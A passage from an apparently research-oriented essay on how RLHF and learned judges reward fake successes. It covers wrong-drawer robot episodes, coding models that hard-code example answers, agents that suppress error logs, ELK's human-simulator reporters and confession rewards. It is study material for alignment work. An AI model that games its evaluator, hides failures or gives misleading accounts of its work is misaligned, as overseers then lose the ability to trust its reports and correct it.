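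### How training reweights outcomes

In this form of training, the policy earns reward but pays a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy. Let p₀(ξ) be the probability of episode ξ under the initial policy and p(ξ) its probability after training. Training maximizes

average of r(ξ) − (1/k) × average of ln(p(ξ) / p₀(ξ))

where r is the reward and both averages run over the new policy's episodes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number k, called the tilt here, is large when the penalty is weak.

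At the best p, shifting a little probability from one episode to another gains nothing. That requires r(ξ) − (1/k) ln(p(ξ) / p₀(ξ)) to be the same for every episode, which gives

p(ξ) = p₀(ξ) × exp(k × r(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When k is small, exp(kr) is close to 1 + kr, so the frequency of an outcome changes by a factor of about

1 + k × (mean reward of that outcome − mean reward of all episodes)

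Under weak optimization, an outcome grows if its mean score is above average, even if the intended outcome scores higher. Under strong optimization, the exponential puts most of the weight on the highest scores, so an outcome with a few very high scores can grow even if its average is poor.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had the higher mean score, and less often on the others.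 This method selects among finished answers rather than training the model, but like training, it favors high scores.

Applying the rule requires knowing how strongly raters prefer an answer, as well as how often they prefer it. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer 60% of the time over each of nine ordinary corrections, but only 1% of the time over a tenth, outstanding correction. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. However, a reward model converts each probability P into a score difference, ln(P / (1 − P)). The difference is +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, an average of −0.09. Corrections therefore get the higher mean score, and weak optimization favors them.

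### The drawer case in numbers

Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer, as instructed, in 17.2% of 512 test episodes. In another 14.1%, it failed to open the middle drawer but pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 2 cm further. Robometer, the judge, gave these two outcomes mean scores of 0.64 and 0.61. The mean over all episodes was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18.

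If every episode had the mean score of its class, a tilt of 2 would multiply the three frequencies by exp(1.28) = 3.60, exp(1.22) = 3.39 and exp(0.36) = 1.43. Rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the predictions in this table:

| Outcome | Before training | Mean score | Predicted at a tilt of 2 | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
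| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.61 | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 47.6% |

Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores slightly below success, because most of the episodes it replaces score far lower.

The close match is partly due to the choice of tilt, which the rule doesn't supply. Luo and colleagues instead reweighted the 512 individual episodes and set the tilt so that the mean score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer openings. The measured increases over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The method did worse with a different starting policy and a different reward, which was a classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels. It predicted a 33.3-point gain in success, but the runs gained 15.9. So the rule predicts the direction of a change more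 reliably than its size. It can only reweight episodes that the initial policy already produces, whereas real training also creates new behavior.

If scores were constant within each class, enough optimization would eventually solve the problem. Wrong-drawer openings would peak at about 37% of episodes, near a tilt of 9, and then decline as successes became more common. But real scores vary, and a wrong-drawer opening can score higher than a success. In a more restricted experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determined its movements, and training settled on the highest-scoring ones. In one run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

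### Was it the judge?

The training procedure itself might have made the robot more likely to pull the wrong drawer. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy in the same way, but based the reward on how far the simulator showed the middle drawer had opened. Success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Training with Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer openings than this control (95% interval ±3.8). RoboReward, the other judge, caused a similar increase.

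The researchers also followed individual starting conditions through training in five runs from a second initial policy. Of the episodes that had been ordinary failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings. Both outcomes grew out of the low-scoring majority, as the rule predicts.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran policies trained in simulation on a physical copy of the drawer cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the control policies in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control.

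A developer could easily have missed the problem, since success went up and the judge looked accurate, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But it scored successes above ordinary failures 91% of the time and above wrong-drawer openings only 54% of the time. The overall figure stayed high because ordinary failures made up 83% of all failures (0.83 × 0.91 + 0.17 × 0.54 ≈ 0.85).

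### Predictions made before training

The stacking experiments are a harder test because Luo and colleagues wrote down their predictions before training. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, so Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase if a near-red decoy stood in that position, but not if the red cube stood there.

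In a third arrangement, the decoy was always in the second position but was sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. Because the policy made the same choice of position whatever the decoy's color, it was predicted to learn to prefer the first position.

| Arrangement | Mean score, wrong stack | Mean score, correct stack | Predicted increase in wrong stacks? | Wrong stacks, before and after |
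|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, red cube second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Red cube first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on a reward for correct stacks eliminated wrong stacks, so the judge again caused the increase.

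The second arrangement also shows that applying the rule requires judgment about which outcomes to compare. Wrong stacks scored 0.52 there, well above the overall mean of 0.34, so comparing them with all episodes would have predicted an increase. Luo and colleagues instead compared them with correct stacks, because a policy that chooses by position trades one kind of stack for the other. They chose this comparison before training, so the results could not have influenced it. Still, anyone applying the rule to a new task has to work out which outcomes compete, because the formula doesn't determine this.

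Developers can use the rule to check a proposed judge. They run the initial policy once, label the outcomes, score the episodes with the judge, and reject it if it scores a known type of fake above the behavior that the fake competes with. This took 120 to 512 episodes in the reported studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and seven of those answers came before training, but the studies cover only two tasks. A more serious limitation is that the check works only for fakes that somebody has thought to label. An unforeseen one would go unnoticed among the other failures.

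Training more gently doesn't avoid the problem. In the runs from the second initial policy, wrong-drawer openings and success increased steadily with distance from that policy, so stopping early would have reduced both.

### Visible evidence, misread

To diagnose Robometer's errors, Luo and colleagues rescored the same frames with different instructions. With the instruction to open the top drawer, episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those in which it had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. With the instruction to pick up a cup, every class of episode averaged below 0.02. Robometer evidently detected that the robot was opening a drawer, but its scores depended little on which drawer the instruction named.

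The evidence was visible here, so the rule's success doesn't show how well it predicts faking when the evidence is missing. The formula uses the scores as given, regardless of what makes them wrong.

Luo and colleagues propose changing the images without changing the judge. After each episode, the software restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again. If the robot pulled the upper drawer instead of the one named, the new frames show the robot moving but the upper drawer staying still. With these frames, Robometer's mean score for wrong-drawer episodes fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean for successes stayed at 0.61.

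Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and correct stacks rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Re-rendering the frames without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

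Training with a simpler rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes. The rule gave a score of zero whenever an unnamed object had moved more than a millimeter. The initial policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so nearly every success scored zero.

The re-rendering method needs a simulator that can restore past states, but the resulting policy can run on a real robot. The method also assumes that the task never requires moving unnamed objects. If the robot had to push a box aside to reach the drawer, the edited images would show the box back in the way.

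### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists reached a related conclusion much earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to spend less effort on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

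In another example, a building contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and divide them between speed and care as the homeowner asks. The homeowner can measure how quickly the work is finished but not how careful it is, and an hour of either is equally tiring. If the homeowner offers any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor will spend all the hours on speed, because an hour of care earns nothing extra. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract has no bonus.

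This result depends on the tasks competing for the same effort. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, rewarding test scores can improve both, and the optimal reward in the model is larger. To predict whether an unmeasured quality will suffer, one has to know whether producing the measured quality helps or hinders it, much as Luo and colleagues had to know which outcomes compete.

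Neglecting an unmeasured task differs from faking a measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her students to improve her rating. This is faking because the scores rose without the learning they were supposed to measure.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on the economics of incomplete contracts to compare a reward function to a contract that can't cover every situation. It recommends that designers plan for a lasting gap between the reward and the goal.

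Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how harmful such a gap can become. They imagine a world with limited resources and several attributes that people value, only some of which are in the AI's objective. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the AI could still reduce it to gain a little more of an included attribute.

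Their example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the omitted attributes can fall much further, the loss can grow without limit under some additional conditions, chiefly that improving any one attribute brings diminishing benefits. In a simulated version of the example, total value rose at first and then fell.

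Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the problem disappears if the AI leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, but they warn that this is hard to arrange. In *CriticHack*, for example, the one-millimeter rule failed because it required everything outside the instruction to stay still, and real successes couldn't meet that requirement. The re-rendered images apply the same condition only to what the judge sees, so the robot can still nudge things.

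### An index of distorted effort

Wang and Huang build on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to predict which qualities an AI agent will neglect. Let w be the importance of a quality to the developer and r the weight that the evaluation gives it. A third number, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the agent's behavior follows the evaluation rather than the developer's real goals. The distortion index of the quality is

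D = λ × (r / w) + (1 − λ)

If the evaluation leaves out a quality, r is zero and D is 1 − λ, the lowest value the index can take. The theory therefore predicts that such a quality will be neglected most severely.

Wang and Huang state that an agent puts too much effort into an evaluated quality when D is above 1 and too little when D is below 1. That isn't true in general, because effort is limited and the qualities compete for it. Suppose the developer cares equally about user satisfaction, accuracy and checking sources, and λ is 0.5. The evaluation gives satisfaction a weight of 5 and accuracy a weight of 2, and ignores source checking. If quality grows with the square root of effort, which the model allows, an agent's effort is divided as follows:

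| Quality | Index D | Agent's effort | Ideal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 3.0 | 78% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 20% | 33% |
| Checking sources | 0.5 | 2% | 33% |

Accuracy gets too little effort even though its index is well above 1, because effort on satisfaction is rewarded much more. A quality's index therefore has to be compared with those of the other qualities. In this example, the quality with the lowest index is still the most neglected.

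Calculating the index requires a list of everything that matters, the importance of each item to the developer, and an estimate of λ from the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. That estimate will be unreliable if the agent can tell when someone is evaluating it. Even a perfect index would predict only where an agent will make too little effort. It could predict that an agent is likely to skimp on reading files, but not whether the agent will admit it or claim to have read them all. Wang and Huang illustrate the index with known habits such as flattery and padding, and leave controlled experiments to future work.

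### Does coverage vanish as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang also claim that as agents get more tools, the share of relevant qualities that an evaluation covers falls toward zero. Their argument counts one quality for the correct use of each tool and at least one more for each pair of tools that interact, such as whether the agent passes a search result correctly to a spreadsheet. With T tools and a fraction α of pairs interacting, there are at least

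T + α × T(T − 1) / 2

qualities. This grows with the square of T. If each check costs at least some fixed amount and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², coverage must shrink toward zero.

The algebra is correct, but it depends on α staying constant as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by pointing out that α can't be zero, since there would be little reason to combine tools that never interact. But α could still keep falling without reaching zero. A calendar may interact with email and a contact list, but adding a hundred unrelated tools doesn't proportionately increase the number of tools it interacts with. The next table compares the two assumptions for a developer who can run only two checks per tool.

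| Tools | Coverage if 10% of all pairs interact | Coverage if each tool interacts with four others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 67% |
| 100 | 34% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 67% |

Under the second assumption, there are 3T qualities, so coverage stays constant if the budget grows in proportion to the number of tools. Real software probably lies between these cases, and finding out where would require counting interactions in actual agent systems.

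The assumption that each quality takes a fixed amount of resources to evaluate is also doubtful. Comparing the final database with a correct one can catch errors from many combinations of tools at once, without a separate check for each pair. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score covers only one quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But their own model sums the rewards for all evaluated qualities, and the agent maximizes that total. By that reasoning, the evaluation in their main theorem would also cover only one quality. A single score can depend on a hundred different errors, even though the agent can't tell from the score which one it made.

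None of this makes it safe to give an agent more tools without extending the evaluation. Any practical set of checks will miss some interactions, and a few of them may matter a great deal. Wang and Huang suggest a direct test but do not run it. They would give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure qualities that the evaluation does not cover.

### What makes a fake likely?

A behavior is likely to be faked when the fake looks like the real thing in the overseer's view, scores higher than the behavior it would replace, and is easier to reach than the real outcome.

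If the fake and the real outcome look the same, they get the same score, so the reweighting rule multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Which one is more common therefore depends on how often the policy initially produces each. Suppose a robot hand starts out hovering in front of an object in 2% of episodes and grasping it in 0.1%. There will still be 20 hovers for every grasp even if the two together come to fill almost every episode. J_obs rises throughout, mostly through deceptive inflation.

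If the view reveals a difference and the judge scores the fake lower for it, real successes become more common relative to the fake. The fake can still become more common for a while, as the wrong drawer did, if most other behavior scores even lower. Schroeder and colleagues' SOLE-R1 gave hovering grippers low scores, and policies trained with it seldom learned to exploit it. A fake that scores higher than the real outcome is worse, because further optimization then replaces successes with fakes.

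How easily training reaches a fake depends on more than the fake's initial frequency. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems where a program earned full reward for passing either the real tests or just the examples printed in the problem. A correct program, a flawed one that happened to pass the examples, and one that hard-coded the example answers therefore all earned the same reward. Under the rule, their proportions on each problem would stay the same. Yet hard-coding, initially much rarer than honest but flawed attempts, came to dominate.

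A likely reason is that the rule treats every problem separately, while what a neural network learns on one problem affects how it handles others. Hard-coding works on any problem with printed examples, so training reinforces it across all of them, whereas a correct algorithm for one problem may not help much with another.

The initial policy is even less useful for predicting how soon a fake takes over. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the programs exploit a loophole. Some policies that hacked more at the start reached this point later than policies that had hacked less. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also changed the timing. Putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset, perhaps because the hard problems, where correct programs are rare, came last.

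Deng and colleagues' simulator learns how reinforcing a behavior on one problem affects the others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they used it to predict the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. The average error was 11.3%, about half that of an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. In one set-up both methods had zero error, probably because hacking never took over before training ended. Excluding that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. They also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, which delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. Both uses required completed training runs in the same environment and a detector for the hack, so the method can forecast the spread of a known shortcut but can't reveal one that nobody has noticed.

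## Can a learner correct for what the overseer did not see?

Standard RLHF rewards a fake even when it was predicted, because it credits the overseer's approval to the episode that happened rather than the one the overseer believed had happened. A learner given the overseer's beliefs could credit the approval to the believed episode instead. If a person likes a clip because the robot hand seems to be holding the object, the learner should infer that holding the object is good, not that hovering in front of it is. Another approach is to ask the AI system what happened, since it may have information that the overseer lacks.

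### Crediting the believed episode

Take the overseer who is 90% sure that a hand overlapping the object on camera has grasped it, and add a third episode in which the hand plainly stays away from the object. The overseer's beliefs form a small matrix, B:

| View | Real grasp | Hover | Hand stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand overlaps the object | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hand is clear of the object | 0 | 0 | 1 |

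Each row gives the probabilities that the overseer assigns to the three episodes after seeing that view. If the true returns are 10, 0 and 0, the overseer expects a return of 9 after the first view and 0 after the second. Comparisons reveal this difference, and standard RLHF then assigns a return of 9 to both the grasp and the hover.

A learner that knows B looks instead for returns that would explain the 9. Counting the hand that stays away as 0, it has one equation:

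0.9 × (value of a grasp) + 0.1 × (value of a hover) = 9

The true values, 10 for a grasp and 0 for a hover, solve the equation. Values of 0 for a grasp and 90 for a hover also solve it, and a policy trained on those would learn to hover instead of grasping. Both solutions predict every choice the overseer makes between these views, so more comparisons only produce the same equation.

A learner can correct for what the overseer did not see if it has the right outside information. For example, if it is given the information that hovering is worth exactly as much as staying away, because neither moves the object, it can calculate that a hover is worth 0 and a grasp is worth 10.

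### What comparisons can reveal at best

Lang and colleagues prove the general version. They assume that the learner has unlimited comparisons, knows B exactly, knows which view the overseer had, and knows that the overseer chooses by the logistic formula. Another return function G̃ then leads to exactly the same choices as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to what they call the ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ. The first set, the kernel of B, contains every list of returns that averages to zero in every view. For the robot hand these are the multiples of (1, −9, 0), because raising the value of a grasp by 1 and lowering that of a hover by 9 leaves the view's value unchanged. The second set, im Γ, contains the return functions that are possible in the first place, meaning those that come from adding up rewards for the states an episode passes through.

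The proof is short:

1. The logistic formula can be run backwards, so the choices fix the difference in value between any two views.
2. Each row of B adds up to 1, so adding c to every return adds c to the value of every view and changes no choice. G̃ therefore fits the choices exactly when G̃ − G − c is in the kernel of B.
3. G̃ and G both come from rewards for states, so G̃ − G − c does too, which places it in im Γ.

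The ambiguity is harmful, unlike the constant, which raises every policy's score equally. No learning algorithm can remove the ambiguity without further assumptions, because the choices don't contain the missing information.

If the overseer sees everything, B is the identity matrix and there is no ambiguity. If the view is restricted and each episode always produces the same view, there are usually fewer views than episodes, in which case the kernel of B must contain nonzero vectors. The ambiguity then remains unless im Γ excludes all of those vectors.

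### Why one installation task is solvable and the other is not

In Lang and colleagues' NumPy example, a quiet log means either a silent success or no attempt, but the learner can resolve this ambiguity by working out the value of not trying from other episodes. Doing nothing leaves a different log from trying and failing to install NumPy without Python, so the learner can compare the two episodes to find how much a failure lowers the value. Adding that amount to the value of a visible failure with Python installed gives the value of stopping after installing Python, which is the zero point of the scale used earlier.

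The value of a silent success is then the only unknown left for the quiet log. At 90% trust, the overseer values the log at 4.5, so a silent success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5, which is correct.

The CUDA example, with its hidden error messages, remains ambiguous. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of these two outcomes from the overseer's choices. Suppose the overseer thinks them equally likely. Both are truly worth 11, but the choices would be the same if a success with logging were worth 0 and a success with errors suppressed were worth 22. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, those wrong values give the hiding policy an average of 8.5 and honest logging an average of −2.

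The same matrix also leaves the learner unable to separate the value of stopping after the drivers from the value of hiding a failure. At 90% suspicion, their true values of 1 and −5 average −4.4, but so do −3.5 and −4.5. The method that worked for NumPy can't be used here because it starts from an unambiguous case of doing nothing, and even an empty log might conceal a failed attempt.

### The belief-aware experiments

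Lang and colleagues built B into the training procedure and compared the result with standard RLHF in four settings, again with a synthetic overseer and r = 1. They repeated each training run ten times and got the same policy every time.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
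| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Logs errors | Stops after drivers | Stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust | Doesn't install | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard RLHF found it in none. Belief-aware learning failed in the setting in the first row because of the remaining ambiguity.

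Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. The ambiguity remained, so the learner could have settled on −3.5 for stopping and −4.5 for a hidden failure. Openly logging an attempt (−2.5 on average) would then have looked best, and the learner would have repeated the mistake of standard RLHF. Only the two NumPy results follow from the theorem, and they come from one tiny environment with an overseer who behaves exactly as the theory assumes.

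A learner that knows the overseer's beliefs can even do worse than one that simply maximizes J_obs. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions fit all the feedback, but the policies that maximize them do worse than the policy that maximizes J_obs. They suggest looking for learners that act conservatively when several return functions fit the feedback.

### When the learner has the beliefs slightly wrong

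Nobody will ever know B exactly, but a second theorem shows that small errors in it can be tolerated when the ambiguity is zero. If the error in the assumed B is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to it, and the loss in true return has a similar limit. The theorem doesn't apply when the ambiguity isn't zero.

How small is small enough depends on how strongly the overseer's beliefs bear on the quantity in question. The NumPy example shows this well. Suppose the learner overestimates the overseer's trust by five percentage points:

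| Overseer's trust | Learner's assumption | Inferred value of a silent success (truly 5) | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 4.7 | Default logging |
| 10% | 15% | 3.3 | Verbose logging |

In the second row, the overseer thinks silent successes are very unlikely, so their value barely affects the feedback, and the learner has to divide by a small number to recover it. The result is again overjustification, caused by an error that made no difference in the first row.

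More feedback wouldn't help. In the related problem that Zolnouri and Cayci study, extra comparisons also shrink only one part of the error bound and don't reduce the part that comes from an inaccurate model.

The learner can't get B from the same comparisons either. A quiet log valued at 4.5 could reflect 90% trust in something worth 5 or 45% trust in something worth 10. Lang and colleagues cite a general result by Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), who showed that one can't learn both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. Developers would need separate evidence about beliefs, and the simplest way to get it is to ask overseers what they think happened. This is easy for a clip of a robot hand but much harder for a software session that could have gone thousands of ways, and different overseers will believe different things.

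### Beliefs about features

In Lang and Forré's version, which uses features instead of whole episodes, the true return adds up the features that an episode has, and the overseer's rating adds up the features that the overseer believes it has:

G(ξ) = Σ (true strength of feature i in ξ) × wᵢ

rating of view o = Σ (believed strength of feature i in o) × wᵢ

The weights wᵢ are the overseer's values and are the same in both lines. A learner that has the believed strengths can solve for the weights from the ratings and then apply them to the true strengths.

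In one of their examples, a reviewer rates four pieces of code. The table gives the feature strengths that the reviewer believes in.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Code D contains a security vulnerability that the reviewer missed. Because the first column is all zeros, the ratings contain no information about the weight of a vulnerability, so the learner could end up with a return function that rewards vulnerabilities. The algebra is the same as for a restricted view, although the reviewer had all the code and missed the vulnerability through lack of skill.

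Suppose there is also code E, which is valid too but has a vulnerability that the reviewer notices. If the reviewer gives 3 to D and −5 to E, then validity is worth 3 and a vulnerability −8, so the learner can lower D's score from 3 to −5 even though the reviewer never found D's vulnerability.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity. A model is complete if the true features of every possible episode can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that the overseer has believed in. Overseers can therefore make many mistakes, but they have to recognize each kind of problem at least some of the time, because the learner can't work out from feedback how bad a fake is if no overseer ever detects it.

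To revise the rating of D, though, the learner must already know that D has a vulnerability and that the reviewer missed it. A developer who knew this could just tell the reviewer. The method is useful mainly when the information is stored in a neural network in a form nobody can read.

### Covering models and foundation models

That is the situation Lang and Forré have in mind, and it means nobody can list the overseer's features either. They show that the learner can instead use a belief model that covers the overseer's. One belief model covers another if, for every set of weights in the second, the first has weights that give the same true returns and the same ratings. A covering model is at least as ambiguous as the overseer's true model, but if it is complete, any weights that reproduce the overseer's ratings also give the right returns.

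The worked example has a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The overseer looks from below and can't see which row the hand or the button is in. Only pressing the button while the hand is on the same square earns reward, and the overseer thinks only about where the hand is relative to the button.

The learner's model treats all sixteen arrangements as different, so it doesn't share the overseer's concepts. It still covers the overseer's model, and it is complete as long as the learner assumes that only presses can earn reward and that rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change the reward. Without the symmetry assumption, the learner could assign a press a reward in one arrangement and an equal penalty in the mirror image, and it could never detect the error from the ratings.

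For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, and treating their internal activations as the features:

1. Give a network the overseer's view and record its activations. This network stands in for the overseer, so it should miss what the overseer misses.
2. Fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum matches the overseer's ratings.
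3. Give a capable network the whole episode and apply the same weights to its activations.

They suggest three ways to get the stand-in. If the overseer only lacks information, the same network can fill both roles, with less information in step 1 than in step 3. If the overseer also lacks skill, one could prompt the network to think like a typical human evaluator or use an earlier, less capable checkpoint. They call this the most speculative part of the plan, because a network that imitates a person's answers may not have the person's blind spots in its activations.

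The first version is close to ordinary RLHF but changes what the reward model sees during training. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model may read the whole episode while it learns from an overseer who saw only part of it, so it learns to associate hidden error messages with approval. In this version, the reward model learns only from what the overseer saw and gets the full episode afterwards.

I doubt that the completeness condition holds for very capable networks. Such a network probably represents both what is in a scene and how the scene would look to a person. Weights on "looks like a grasp" would then fit the ratings as well as weights on "is a grasp", and would produce G_obs again in step 3. The training views would have to separate the two features, but views that the overseer misjudges can't do that, because the overseer rates them by how they look.

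Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. They recommend starting with synthetic overseers whose beliefs the researchers choose, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity, and then varying how much the overseer sees. The theory would give a definite prediction for each case. They also suggest testing the stand-in separately by checking whether its activations contain the features people notice in the same view.

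*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) pursues a similar goal differently, by training a language model on feedback from overseers of varying quality and telling it the quality each time. It then instructs the trained model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This avoids writing down anyone's beliefs, but it relies on the model extrapolating from better overseers to a perfect one. The model could instead learn to predict what a very careful person would approve of, which fits the same trend.

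### Asking the system itself

If an AI system has information that its overseer lacks, the overseer might ask for it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this idea through an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses, and people watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show for a possible sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

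Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict a reassuring video after such actions, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somehow. Information about the tampering is therefore in the network, although it isn't in the video. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call this latent knowledge. They imagine adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

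People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
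|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a fake | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only the first two kinds of case, both reporters get a perfect score. If it includes a case of the third kind, people will label it "yes", and the human simulator will score better. Ordinary labeling mistakes have the same effect. If 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong, the honest reporter's answers will differ from those 100 labels, while a perfect simulator will reproduce all the errors.

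A human simulator gives the overseer no new evidence, because its answers depend on what the overseer would believe anyway. An overseer who relies on it still rewards J_obs, but with more confidence.

### Attempts to tell the two reporters apart

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then supply the labels, since the operator knows what the trick was. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong and loses reward.

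Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply that training could produce a better simulator instead of an honest reporter. The simulator would imitate an observer who checks for all hundred flaws, and it would pass every test a human operator could set, but it would still fail when the AI system finds a trick that isn't among the hundred. They also find counterexamples to two further strategies, which use AI assistance or better models of the world to improve human understanding.

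Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that doesn't depend on labels. It uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with the diamond stolen and the camera hacked. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, so training could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. The weakness I see is that a reporter could distinguish the two situations by an irrelevant detail, such as the brand of the thief's gloves.

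These are arguments about what could happen in the worst case. Christiano, Cotra and Xu treat their research as a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other wins by describing one plausible situation where it fails. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports a counterexample to every strategy its researchers had tried, and adds that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

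In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. So removing the labeling mistakes would take away one advantage of the human simulator but would not rule it out.

The theorem rules out only certainty, so it is compatible with training that produces honest agents nearly every time. It also covers only methods that depend on behavior. A method that examines how the network arrives at its answers might still distinguish a translator from a simulator that answers identically.

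### Rewarding a confession separately

Even without a solution to the worst case, developers can get some use out of asking an agent what it did. After a task, they can request a confession, a separate account of any shortcuts or failures, and reward it for honesty alone. An agent that skipped half the files then loses no task reward by admitting it in the confession. This works only while the two rewards are separate, because an agent has a reason to hide its shortcuts if developers use the confession to lower its task reward.

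A confession also can't contain information the agent doesn't have, so an agent that unknowingly passes on a subagent's false claim may have nothing to confess. In other cases the information is available to the agent, and a prompt to check the record, like the reminders in *MCAIR*, can get the agent to report it.

Deciding which confessions are honest is harder. Suppose the grader sees only the final report and the confession. It believes a claim to have read every file 70% of the time, and an admission of skipped files 95% of the time, since agents seem to have little reason to invent faults. An agent then does best to say it skipped files, even if it read them all. The developers want this admission only from agents that did skip files. Training would produce many confessions, and the overseer couldn't tell which were true without something to check them against.

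## Do more cameras or sensors remove the incentive to fake?

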